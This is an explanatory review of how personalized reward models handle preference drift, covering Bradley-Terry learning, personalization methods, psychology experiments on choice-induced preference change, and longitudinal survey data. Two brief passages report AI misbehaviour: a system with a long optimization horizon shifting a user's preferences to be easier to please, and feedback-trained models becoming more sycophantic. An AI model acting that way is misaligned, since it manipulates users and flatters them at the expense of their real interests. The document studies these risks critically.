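# Preference drift within individual users and nonstationary personalized rewards

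## Personalized rewards and the ways one person's choices can vary

A personalized reward is a function, learned from one person's feedback, that scores how well an output or action suits that person. An AI assistant can use it to pick the best of several draft answers, and a developer can use it to train the assistant toward answers that score well. Someone who wanted long explanations in March may want two sentences in June, then a long explanation again on a quiet Sunday. Preference drift is a lasting change in what one person prefers, rather than a momentary variation. A reward function is nonstationary if the score it gives the same output changes over time. Much of what looks like drift is inconsistency in people's answers.

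*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses preference change because the usual methods for making AI systems act on human preferences optimize one unchanging reward, while people's preferences change and the AI system may help change them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all carry information about a user between sessions, so preference change is now a practical question too.

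A hypothetical user, Petra, has agreed to keep her housing cooperative's accounts but knows nothing about bookkeeping. She asks an assistant about invoices, depreciation, and what to write to a neighbour who hasn't paid. The assistant has to learn how long and how blunt its answers to her should be. ChatGPT users can already choose a style manually. OpenAI describes an "Efficient" setting that is concise and plain, and a "Cynical" one that gives blunt help with some sarcasm. With a personalized reward, the assistant would have to infer Petra's preferred style from her reactions alone.

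### From choices to a reward

A reward model is the program that computes the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each pair of prompt and answer. Developers train it on human judgments. Most often a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, sometimes on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". People can also rate a single answer, either from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. Developers can turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one to the same prompt.

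A formula has to connect the choices to the scores, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a short, blunt answer has a reward of 1 for Petra and a long, gentle one has a reward of 0. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that she picks the short answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. With equal rewards it would be 50%, and with a difference of 3 it would be 95%. So even though Petra's preference is fixed, under the model she would still pick the long answer about 27 times in 100.

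The developer knows the choices but not the rewards, so training uses the formula in reverse to infer rewards from choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. It is 0.31 if Petra picks the short answer and 1.31 if she picks the long one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, and the surprising choice pulls on the score difference 2.7 times as hard as the expected one. The pull is equally strong whether Petra has changed her mind or clicked carelessly.

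The formula depends only on differences between rewards, as Lambert points out, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability. If Petra has a good week and likes every answer a little more, her comparisons will not reveal it, though her ratings might. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) includes a separate parameter for how noisy the feedback is, and treats it as known and equal for all users. If such a parameter multiplies the reward difference and its value is unknown, choices reveal only the product of the two. The data would then look the same whether Petra had grown careless or had come to care less about style. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends the Bradley-Terry model for its simple loss, not as a full account of why preferences vary.

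### Making the reward personal

A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices averages their preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The shared model gives both answers about the same score, which serves neither user. A personalized model adds the user as an input, so r(x, y), the reward of answer y to prompt x, becomes r(u, x, y) for user u.

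One way to do this is to give each user a vector, a short list of numbers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn a set of general features from many people's choices, freeze them, and then fit only the weights that a new person puts on each feature. Learned features need not have names, but in Petra's case two could be brevity and bluntness, each running from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A short, blunt answer then scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and a long, gentle one scores 0, which are the rewards in the calculation above. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) also uses a vector, but infers it, along with a measure of uncertainty, from a few of the user's comparisons.

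A written profile can serve the same purpose. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model guess why a user made each choice, test those guesses against the user's other choices, and write a short persona from the guesses that hold up. The persona is then added to the scoring model's prompt, along with the most informative of the user's past choices. Petra's persona might read, "New to bookkeeping, wants the answer first, doesn't mind hearing that she is wrong." The method has to work with little data, often 5 to 15 comparisons per person.

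The third option is a memory store, which keeps separate entries about the user and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the memories an input to the reward, so the score covers both the quality of an answer and whether it draws on the user's past in a way the user likes. ChatGPT has such a store. According to OpenAI, it keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while the details it takes from past chats can change over time. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Tom's Guide) reports that a newer version rewrites its memories automatically as the user's life changes, and The Decoder describes a summary page where users can correct individual entries.

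Vectors, profiles and memory stores go out of date differently. In a vector, an old preference remains as a somewhat inaccurate weight, and nobody can see the error. In a profile, it remains as a sentence that is no longer true. A memory store may hold both the old preference and the new one, in which case the outcome depends on which entry the system retrieves.

### One fixed reward, or one that depends on time

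Most of this work assumes that each person has one fixed reward function. Ryan and colleagues define an unknown function for each user but do not index it by time. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) and *PAFO* (2026), which both propose personalized reward models, list the assumption among their limitations. The assumption is convenient because, if Petra's reward never changes, a choice from last year is as informative as one from this morning, any inconsistency must be noise, and more data always helps. Lambert traces the habit to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards that the designer normally fixes in advance, whereas he writes that human preferences "constantly drift".

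The nonstationary version adds time, so that r(u, x, y) becomes r(u, x, y, t), and the Bradley-Terry probability at time t uses the rewards at time t. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) let the reward depend on a hidden user state that stays constant until a life event changes part of it. Carroll and colleagues use a broader state that includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and they let the system's own actions change it.

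Suppose Petra's weight on brevity changes from 0.6 to −0.6 while her weight on bluntness stays at 0.4. The short, blunt answer now scores −0.2, and the long, gentle one still scores 0. The best answer for her is now a long, blunt one, which scores 0.4. If the assistant keeps giving short, blunt answers, it loses 0.6 each time, or 6 over ten answers. That total is its dynamic regret, the reward an algorithm loses relative to one that always knew the person's current preference. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version that counts wrong actions.

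### Five causes of a changed answer

In April, the assistant showed Petra two answers to a question about late invoices, one short and blunt and the other long and gentle, and she chose the short one. In June, it showed her the same pair and she chose the long one.

A different answer may be only response noise, which is variation in a person's answers to the same question when her preference has not changed. She may have skimmed, found the two answers close, or hit the wrong button. In that case, the assistant should change its estimate only slightly and give more weight to her other choices taken together. Averaging over choices works only if the errors fall in both directions. A screen layout that always favours the answer on the left produces a bias that repetition does not remove.

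Or Petra may be having a bad day. She has just quarrelled with the neighbour who owes the money, and tonight she would like some patience. Context dependence is a stable pattern in which a person prefers different things in different situations or moods. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, lists urgency, stress and confidence among the things that shift what one user wants. The assistant should keep both preferences and learn when each applies. Petra's reward will look nonstationary every time she has a bad day unless its inputs include her situation. If the assistant can observe that situation, it can add it to the inputs, and the reward that seemed to change over time turns out to be a fixed function of more inputs.

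Two months of bookkeeping may also have changed what she wants. In April she wanted to know which number goes in which box, and now she wants to know why. This is preference drift, which is usually gradual, so the assistant should give her older choices less and less weight. It can't assume which way her preferences will drift, because the more familiar pattern, which Gârbacea describes, is for experts to want less background than novices.

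A life event can also change a person's preferences in a day. Suppose the cooperative elects Petra treasurer, and she must now defend the accounts before forty neighbours. Several of her preferences may change together, and she will probably mention the election but not the changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks without saying so, which leaves her last explicit statement out of date. Since many events don't change preferences (repeated surveys measure how many), the right response is to doubt the old estimate and ask the user.

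The remaining possibility is that the assistant changed Petra's preferences. Suppose its long, reassuring answers earned more thumbs up in May, so it produced more of them, and she has come to need the reassurance. This would be an induced preference shift, a change in a person's preferences caused by the system that serves them. People disagree about what the assistant should do. At the least, it should not treat her new satisfaction as proof that it has served her well, and it should give her a real chance to compare the style she is used to with the alternatives. But teaching her bookkeeping also changed what she wants, and few people would object to that. Carroll and colleagues show that one can retell an example of influence so that the influence seems welcome, without changing the mathematics. The system's optimization horizon, the number of future steps of reward it counts when it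 chooses an action, also matters. A system that counts only the next answer may shift Petra's preferences by accident, while one that counts a year of answers may earn more reward by making her easier to please, an incentive studied in formal models.

### Why the data look alike

All five stories end with the same click. Petra picks the long, gentle answer 27% of the time under the original weights and 55% of the time after her taste for brevity flips, so her choice in June is only about twice as likely if she has changed. An initial estimate of 10% for the chance of such a change would therefore rise to a little under 19%. Three such choices in a row would raise it to 49% if they were independent, but choices made during the same bad week are not independent.

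Repeating the questions doesn't quickly show whether a person's preferences have changed, either. Test-retest agreement is the share of judgments that stay the same when the same person repeats them later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counts a judgment as the same if the person favours the same answer, however strongly. With a fixed reward difference of 1 and independent choices, Petra would favour the same answer both times in 61% of pairs. If her taste for brevity flips between the two sessions, agreement falls to 48%. In a test with fifty repeated pairs, chance alone typically moves the share by about seven points.

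A choice also doesn't reveal its reason, which Ryan and colleagues call the problem of preference attribution. Petra may have chosen the long answer because it contained the one fact she needed, rather than because she likes long answers. A new preference also starts out as a few odd choices. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) warns against dismissing these as noise and suggests that a system may treat a preference as tentative before promoting or dropping it.

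In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user asks an assistant for her favourite drink and tells it that this is Coke. The next day she is sleepy and turns down the Coke, explaining that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day the assistant brings tea, and she says she now likes coffee. The correction about tea adds a condition to the assistant's memory, while the one about coffee replaces an entry, and the assistant can tell them apart only because she explains the difference. The assistant would ask if it had no stored preference, but it has no reason to ask when a stored preference is outdated, because it can't tell that the preference has changed. It finds out only by making a mistake, and only if the user corrects it.

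Petra will usually read the short answer, sigh, and type a follow-up question. If the assistant has stopped offering long answers, it will also have no comparisons that could show she has started to prefer them. Li and colleagues state formally that the same history of conversations can fit several different sequences of user states, because nobody observes those states. To narrow them down, a researcher needs information that ordinary use rarely supplies, such as the same question asked twice within a few days, a note of the person's mood, ratings from before and after an event, or a comparable group of people who never used the assistant.

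## Laboratory experiments on context, mood, experience and repeated choice

Laboratory experiments can collect much of the information that ordinary use of an assistant rarely provides. Psychologists have mostly studied choices among snacks, posters and holiday destinations. Their experiments show that a person's choices change easily, and also that researchers can mistake noise for change, as they did in one case for half a century.

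### Hunger now and hunger next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose fruit (an apple or a banana) or junk food (chocolate bars, crisps or coated nuts) for delivery a week later at a stated time, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most of them would be hungry. They also placed their orders at one of these two times, which made four groups of 50. A week later the researchers came back, said they had no record of the orders, and let everyone choose again.

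| When ordering | At delivery | Ordered junk food | Took junk food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | about 55% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | about 43% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

In Read and van Leeuwen's study, among people whose snack would arrive just after lunch, about 43% of those who were hungry when they ordered chose junk food, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. This tendency to let current tastes influence predictions of future ones is called projection bias. People also took their future hunger into account. Read and van Leeuwen estimate that being hungry while ordering raised the share of junk food by 19 percentage points and that expecting to be hungry at delivery raised it by 32, though the difference between these estimates could be due to chance. Other temporary states have similar effects. In an experiment by Loewenstein,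 Prelec and Shatto, which Read and van Leeuwen describe, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose after the questions had made them curious.

Choices changed more at delivery. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit switched to junk food, while only about five of the 101 who had ordered junk food switched to fruit. If careless answers had caused the switches, more people would have switched from junk food to fruit. Failure to foresee hunger doesn't fully explain the change either, because even people who were hungry both times ordered more fruit than they took.

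But their tastes need not have drifted. Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch with a formula in which a person counts today's benefit in full and multiplies all later benefits by a factor β, which is below 1:

value = benefit today + β × (sum of later benefits)

Suppose β is 0.5, fruit yields 25 in the first period and 200 in the next, and chocolate yields 100 in each. At the moment of eating, fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. A week earlier, all the benefits are in the future, so fruit is worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and chocolate is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. A person who follows the same rule both times therefore orders fruit a week ahead but switches to chocolate when it is time to eat.

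On that reading, the snack experiment shows context dependence, and a reward function that includes hunger and delay as inputs could be stationary. That still wouldn't settle whether an assistant should follow what the user planned to eat or what they want when the time comes. The researchers also inferred hunger from the time of day rather than measuring it, so end-of-day tiredness may account for part of the difference.

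### Preferences worked out while answering

Most people know whether they like bananas, but they may have no existing preference about something less familiar and may have to form one on the spot. Psychologists call such a preference constructed, an idea closely associated with Paul Slovic. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, place Slovic's account among the theories in which choosing can create or alter a preference. If people form a preference while answering, the way the question is asked can influence it. Two ways of asking may lead people to rank the same two options in opposite orders, which researchers call a preference reversal. Yoon and Venkatraman (2025), in *Choosing Versus Rejecting*, compare choosing the option one likes with rejecting the option one dislikes. They note that earlier research found distinct cognitive processes behind the two.

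Asking people for their reasons may not help separate a new preference from a passing one. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam in a taste test, the experimenters secretly switched the jams, and the tasters then justified a choice they hadn't made. An assistant that relies on Petra's explanations may sometimes store a reason she has just made up.

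In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of asking about a preference from the preference itself, so they taught participants the scoring for a small delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and earns 50 at its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short routes and said which they preferred. Because everyone had learned the same scoring, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to how people turned scores into choices.

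There are at least two sensible ways to compare the routes. One is to add up the points on each. The other is to measure each route's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play. Suppose the destination is six moves away. Route A spends three moves fetching a coin in the wrong direction and scores −2. Route B spends three moves heading straight for the destination and scores −3, so A has more points. But after A the vehicle still needs nine moves and finishes with 39 points, while after B it finishes with 44. A therefore has a regret of 5 and B has none.

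In the first experiment, 124 people judged between 35 and 50 pairs of routes each. One group saw each route's points on the screen, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Neither of the first two groups was told to use the numbers, but their choices fitted the displayed quantity better than the control group's did. The researchers then taught participants, ten per group, to calculate one quantity or the other, and this also brought their choices closer to the quantity they had learned. When participants moved on to a new game with a spaceship, only the training in points carried over. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left little for the training to change. Rewording the question also brought choices closer to the intended rule, but the effect was significant only for some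 combinations of rule and game.

The interface also affected the learned rewards. When people had seen the quantity that the learning program assumed they were using, the resulting reward produced near-optimal play more often at almost every dataset size. A developer who redesigns a comparison screen might therefore see many users' learned rewards shift at once, even though no one has changed their mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. Their own evidence concerns sequences of moves. The differences between the rules largely disappear when someone compares two single answers from a chatbot, so these interventions may matter less there.

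### Familiarity and boredom

Repetition alone can make an option more or less appealing. In the mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968, people come to like things because they have encountered them before. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe the effect as robust and replicated in many domains. Satiation works in the opposite direction, so the tenth serving of a favourite dish gives less pleasure than the first. People predict satiation poorly. According to Read and van Leeuwen's summary, Kahneman and Snell found that people greatly overestimated how much repetition would put them off a piece of music or a food. In a study by Read and Loewenstein, people expected to want more variety in their snacks than they did when the time came.

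A break from one kind of answer can help distinguish these effects. If Petra tires of short answers but likes them again after a week of long ones, the assistant can treat her boredom as context dependence and add the answers she recently received to the reward's inputs. If she has grown fond of short answers through familiarity and is still fond of them after the break, her preference has drifted. The assistant can't safely rely on Petra's own prediction of how much variety she will want, because it may be wrong.

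A change in a machine's comfort setting doesn't always mean that the user's preference has changed. Someone who turns up the support from a powered exoskeleton on each of five visits may have come to like more support. But they may also have learned to walk in the device, so that the old setting now feels different, or they may still be trying out settings. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to record how the person walks as well as the setting, and check whether the setting levels off and stays the same after a break. The same problem arises when a driver adjusts a car's automated driving style or an office worker adjusts a thermostat.

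### Whether choosing changes what people like

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm reported that after people chose between two similarly attractive items, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. In his procedure, the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and rate the set again. Researchers then measure the spread, which is the rise in the chosen item's rating plus the fall in the rejected item's. Psychologists usually explained the spread by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having rejected something attractive, which people relieve by revising their opinions. Many later studies found the same spread. If choosing causes it, every comparison an assistant asks Petra to make slightly alters the preference it is meant to measure.

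Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, as long as ratings contain some noise and choices depend partly on what people like. Suppose Petra rates two posters, a Monet and a Kandinsky, at 7 out of 10 each. Her settled liking is 8 for the Monet and 6 for the Kandinsky, but noise has lowered the first rating by a point and raised the second by a point. When she has to choose one, she will probably take the Monet because she likes it more. When she rates the posters again, the new noise averages out to zero, so on average she gives the Monet 8 and the Kandinsky 6. The chosen poster has gone up by 1 and the rejected one down by 1, for a spread of 2. Even if she picks the Kandinsky one time in five, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The spread appears without any change in her preferences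 because she usually chooses the poster she had rated too low.

Egan, Santos and Bloom had four-year-olds choose between two stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. The children picked the rejected sticker 37% of the time. The experimenters compared that figure with 50% and concluded that rejecting the sticker had made the children like it less. They should have compared it with about a third, the rate expected if the children's tastes didn't change and all orders of preference were equally common. If a child prefers sticker A to sticker B, the possible orders, from most to least liked, are ABC, ACB and CAB, and C beats B in two of the three.

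Chen and Risen also offered a general proof, but *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, shows that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. One step of the proof relies on the average gap between two items staying the same when people rank them again, but a gap that is partly due to chance tends to shrink. This flaw doesn't affect the poster example, because items with equal first ratings have no gap to shrink.

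The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints and choose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. Half ranked the prints, made the choice and then ranked them again, as in Brehm's design. The other half ranked the prints twice before choosing, so the choice couldn't have affected either ranking. The spread was 2.20 ranks in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rankings were noisy even within a single session, and 23% of the students reversed the order of the two prints from one ranking to the next. Chen and Risen argue that such reversals can't all be quick changes of taste, because the older ranking still helped to predict the choice after they accounted for the newer one. That test depended on only four students whose choice contradicted their second ranking.

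A second experiment, with 100 students, used conditions more favorable to dissonance. This time the students expected to receive the print they chose, with no other choices competing for the prize. The spread was 1.94 ranks when they chose between the rankings and 0.94 when they chose afterwards. The difference of one rank was about 0.38 standard deviations and fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06).

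Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran the standard procedure 10,000 times on simulated people whose preferences never changed. Ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart after difficult choices, but barely did after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same contrast, so earlier studies that found it had not ruled out noise as the cause.

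Experimenters can avoid the problem by using choices that cannot reflect taste. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash by too fast to read, and asked them to pick one. Only meaningless symbols appeared. The computer then revealed two destinations and put a star over the one the person had "chosen". Ratings of the chosen destinations rose slightly, by less than an eighth of a point on a six-point scale, and ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice and neither rating changed. People apparently had to believe that the choice was theirs. The evidence is thin, however, because the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, the more lenient kind, as Izuma and Murayama note.

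Izuma and Murayama combined four of the corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, against 0.61 in an earlier review. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and estimated an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence of publication bias. At that size, a randomly picked person who had made the choice would show more spread than a randomly picked control about 61% of the time. So choosing does seem to change liking, by about two-thirds as much as the earlier review had suggested.

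Choosing an option may not increase liking for it when money is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a large preregistered online experiment with lotteries that paid real money. They first paired each target lottery, at random, with one that was plainly better or plainly worse, so that anyone who preferred more money to less would reject or accept the target accordingly. They then paired the target with a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. People chose the target almost equally often whether they had earlier accepted or rejected it. But someone who rejects a plainly worse lottery gives up nothing, and so has no dissonance to relieve. People also have less to imagine about a lottery with stated odds than about a place such as Greece. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that any act of choosing increases liking, but weaker evidence against a change after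 a difficult choice.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. People may infer their tastes from their own behaviour. In Alós-Ferrer and Granic's example, a shopper remembers buying a shampoo, forgets that it was on special offer, and concludes that she must like it. Or people may come to like what they choose because they see more of it, which would make the effect a form of mere exposure. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* casts doubt on a related line of evidence for dissonance, from studies in which people write essays against their own views. The cause could matter to an assistant's designer. If people learn their tastes from their own record, reading on a memory page that she prefers short answers might strengthen Petra's preference for them, even when the entry is wrong.

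### How long the changes last

Most free-choice studies measured ratings soon after the choice, so they cannot show whether the change lasts long enough to count as preference drift. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) retested people who had rated and chosen holiday destinations 2.5 to 3 years earlier. Destinations that participants had picked in a difficult choice were still rated higher than at the start. But only 18 of the original 39 participants returned, nine who had made their own choices and nine for whom a computer had chosen. The second nine served as a control by choosing for themselves at the end, after all the ratings.

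Izuma and Murayama doubt that this control works, because a choice made three years later may contain a different amount of noise. They add that the 2012 paper reports no significant difference between the two conditions at the long delay. Another of its results looks like noise. After easy choices, ratings fell over the three years for the chosen destinations, which had mostly started higher, and rose for the rejected ones. This would be expected if chance had affected the first ratings. Sharot and colleagues themselves advise caution about that finding.

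*When Flexibility Is Stable* examines choices between smells over a shorter interval, one week. A week later, people's ratings were still shifted in line with their choices, even when they had forgotten which smell they chose. Given the choice again, they repeated it about 80% of the time. Choosing may have created a preference that lasted a week, or people may have preferred that smell all along and the first ratings were too rough to detect it. Izuma and Murayama count free-choice studies of smell among those most exposed to Chen and Risen's objection.

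Experience with an option may also undo the change. In a 1971 study by Vroom and Deci, which Sharot and colleagues cite, people's inflated opinion of the option they had chosen fell once they had tried it, but their low opinion of the rejected option persisted. The holidays in Sharot's experiments were hypothetical, whereas Petra has to use the answers she gets and may revise her opinion every time she does the accounts. To learn whether a changed preference survives that kind of use, researchers have to follow people through ordinary life, after measuring their preferences often enough to know how much they varied anyway.

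## Repeated surveys and usage records of the same people

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks to learn how often life events change people's preferences, so that they could make the simulated users in HorizonBench realistic. They released the answers with the benchmark. Earlier research had followed broad personality traits over years, which is too coarse for an assistant that has to suggest a restaurant.

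### Ratings before and after a planned event

Participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as spicy food or crowded places, and others concerned values, such as taking risks or making personal sacrifices to help others. Each participant also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks, then listed and rated six preferences it might affect. For example, someone planning to take an evening bookkeeping class might list a liking for studying alone. At the next survey, participants reported whether the event had happened and rated the six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

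Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, up or down. They had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way, and 17.5% of these met the test (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%). The result depends heavily on how large a move counts:

| Smallest move counted | Events with two to five such moves | Ratings that moved, per counted event | Average size of those moves |
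|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

A one-point move, such as from 5 to 6, may mean nothing, while a three-point move takes someone from neutral to the top of the scale. The last column averages only the ratings that moved by at least the threshold, so the average in the three-point row could not have been below 3. The column therefore doesn't show that changes are large when they happen.

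None of these figures is corrected for response noise. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of participants, but not for how far their ratings would have moved if nothing had happened. Suppose nobody's preferences changed and chance alone moved each rating by three or more points 13% of the time. If the six ratings moved independently, at least two would move that far after about 17.5% of events, which would account for the whole effect. Random error with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in each rating would produce changes that large that often.

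But the same error doesn't fit the other rows. It would produce two or more moves of at least two points after about 70% of events, compared with an actual figure of 45.7%. It would produce two or more moves of at least four points after fewer than 2% of events, compared with an actual figure of 6.6%. So equal noise for everyone can't explain the results. Either some events changed preferences a great deal, or some participants answered far more carelessly than others.

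Events that fell through could help decide between these. If people whose evening class was cancelled changed their ratings as often as people who attended one, the class was not the cause. Li and colleagues recorded which events were delayed, cancelled or postponed, but they left those events out of the main estimate and report no comparison with them. They do say the data could be used to study how change depends on whether the event occurred. The comparison would still be imperfect, because someone who cancels a class may have fallen ill or lost a job, which can also change ratings. Looking forward to an event may also change a preference before it happens.

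Participants chose six preferences they expected the event to affect, so preferences picked at random would probably move less. Events such as a divorce or a redundancy may move preferences more, since a planned new experience is usually milder. The estimate also uses only the first follow-up, two weeks later, so it can't distinguish preference drift from passing enthusiasm. Later surveys asked about the same preferences, so the data could show which changes lasted.

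Participants also forecast their own ratings for each later survey. If they had projection bias, like the hungry office workers who ordered snacks a week ahead, their forecasts should change less from survey to survey than the ratings they later gave. Li and colleagues mention this test but don't report its result.

The sample is narrow. About 99% of the participants were between 18 and 39, 80% were single, and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who label data for a living may use a rating scale more consistently than others, or they may click through it faster. The items also concern food, company, work and risk rather than the style of an assistant's answers. The 17.5% is a reasonable starting value for a simulation, but weaker evidence about how often a real user's preferences change. Li and colleagues use 15% in their simulation, where the best of 25 AI models picked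 the right answer 52.8% of the time.

### The same people 22 months later

In 2023, 1,500 people contributed to PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models and ratings of the answers. Each also wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave whatever the task. About 22 months later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 530 of them their old statements and asked whether these still represented their preferences. Of the 530, 488 (92.0%) agreed or strongly agreed. Participants could then edit the statement until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 (46.8%) changed something.

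At least 206 of the 248 people who edited their statement had just agreed with it, since only 42 people had not. The edits averaged 121 characters, about the length of a sentence. Some people only corrected their spelling, while others added an exception, dropped a rule, or made a rule depend on the topic. When the researchers sorted the contents of the statements into themes, only the desire for personalised guidance had become detectably more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

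Participants' experience with AI had changed far more than their statements had. The share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. If regular use greatly changed what people want from AI in general, some sign of it should have appeared in their statements.

But this way of asking makes a finding of stability more likely, because participants read their own words before answering, and agreeing with an old statement takes less effort than writing a new one. The tasters in the jam experiment defended choices they had never made, so participants here may well defend their own earlier statements. A stricter test would have participants write a new statement before seeing the old one, and have someone else compare the two. Also, only about a third of the original participants returned, although they resembled the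 rest in age, gender and region.

### Whether old feedback still fits

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether feedback from 2023 could still improve answers for the same people in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of a small open model from Meta. One learned from everyone's pooled judgments. The other used the same judgments but also learned a vector for each user, much like the vectors in personalized reward models. A third version had no further training and was instead given a written description of the user. Participants talked to these three versions and the original model side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

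Compared with the original model, the pooled version scored 4.33 points higher, the version with personal vectors 5.78 points higher, and the version with a written description 3.61 points lower. Feedback almost two years old was therefore still useful, but most of its value came from what people have in common, and the personal vectors added only about a point and a half.

Drift could explain that small gain, but participants may also simply want similar things, or the vectors may have captured little about each person to begin with. A larger gain from personalization in the same comparison in 2023 would have pointed to drift. Without that earlier measurement, the result is consistent with all three explanations.

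Training on feedback also made the models more sycophantic and more like companions, though nobody had asked for either change. Another language model graded the conversations on a ten-point scale and scored the fine-tuned versions about half a point higher for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. They also scored 0.63 points higher for acting like a companion rather than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings when either trait was stronger. With answer length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. The corresponding increase for specific, concrete advice was about twice as large, so participants weren't responding only to flattery.

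In conversations with at least three user messages, a more sycophantic answer from the model predicted a slightly more sycophantic message from the user. The user's sycophancy predicted the model's more strongly. Kirk and colleagues warn that such loops may harm people in the long run, but their experiment lasted under an hour. A correlation between consecutive messages also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's preferences.

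The researchers then repeated the experiment with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each participant's profile and had it act as that person. The simulated users ranked the four versions in almost the same overall order as the real ones, but they were much less accurate at matching individual preferences. Random guessing would pick a participant's favourite 25% of the time. GPT-4o picked it 40.1% of the time when judging the participant's own four conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations.

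Simulated users who held their own conversations also ranked the version listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the version listed last in only 7.2%. Real users showed no comparable bias, and their conversations varied more between topic areas. Tracking the preferences of simulated users, such as those in HorizonBench, may therefore be easier than tracking those of real people. GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly crude simulator, and newer methods may do better.

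### Repeating a judgment within minutes or days

The participants in that experiment were not entirely consistent even within one sitting. They rated and ranked the same four conversations, and they ranked their highest-rated conversation first in 68.8% of trials. Ties in the ratings may explain some of the mismatches, but preference drift can't explain many because only minutes had passed.

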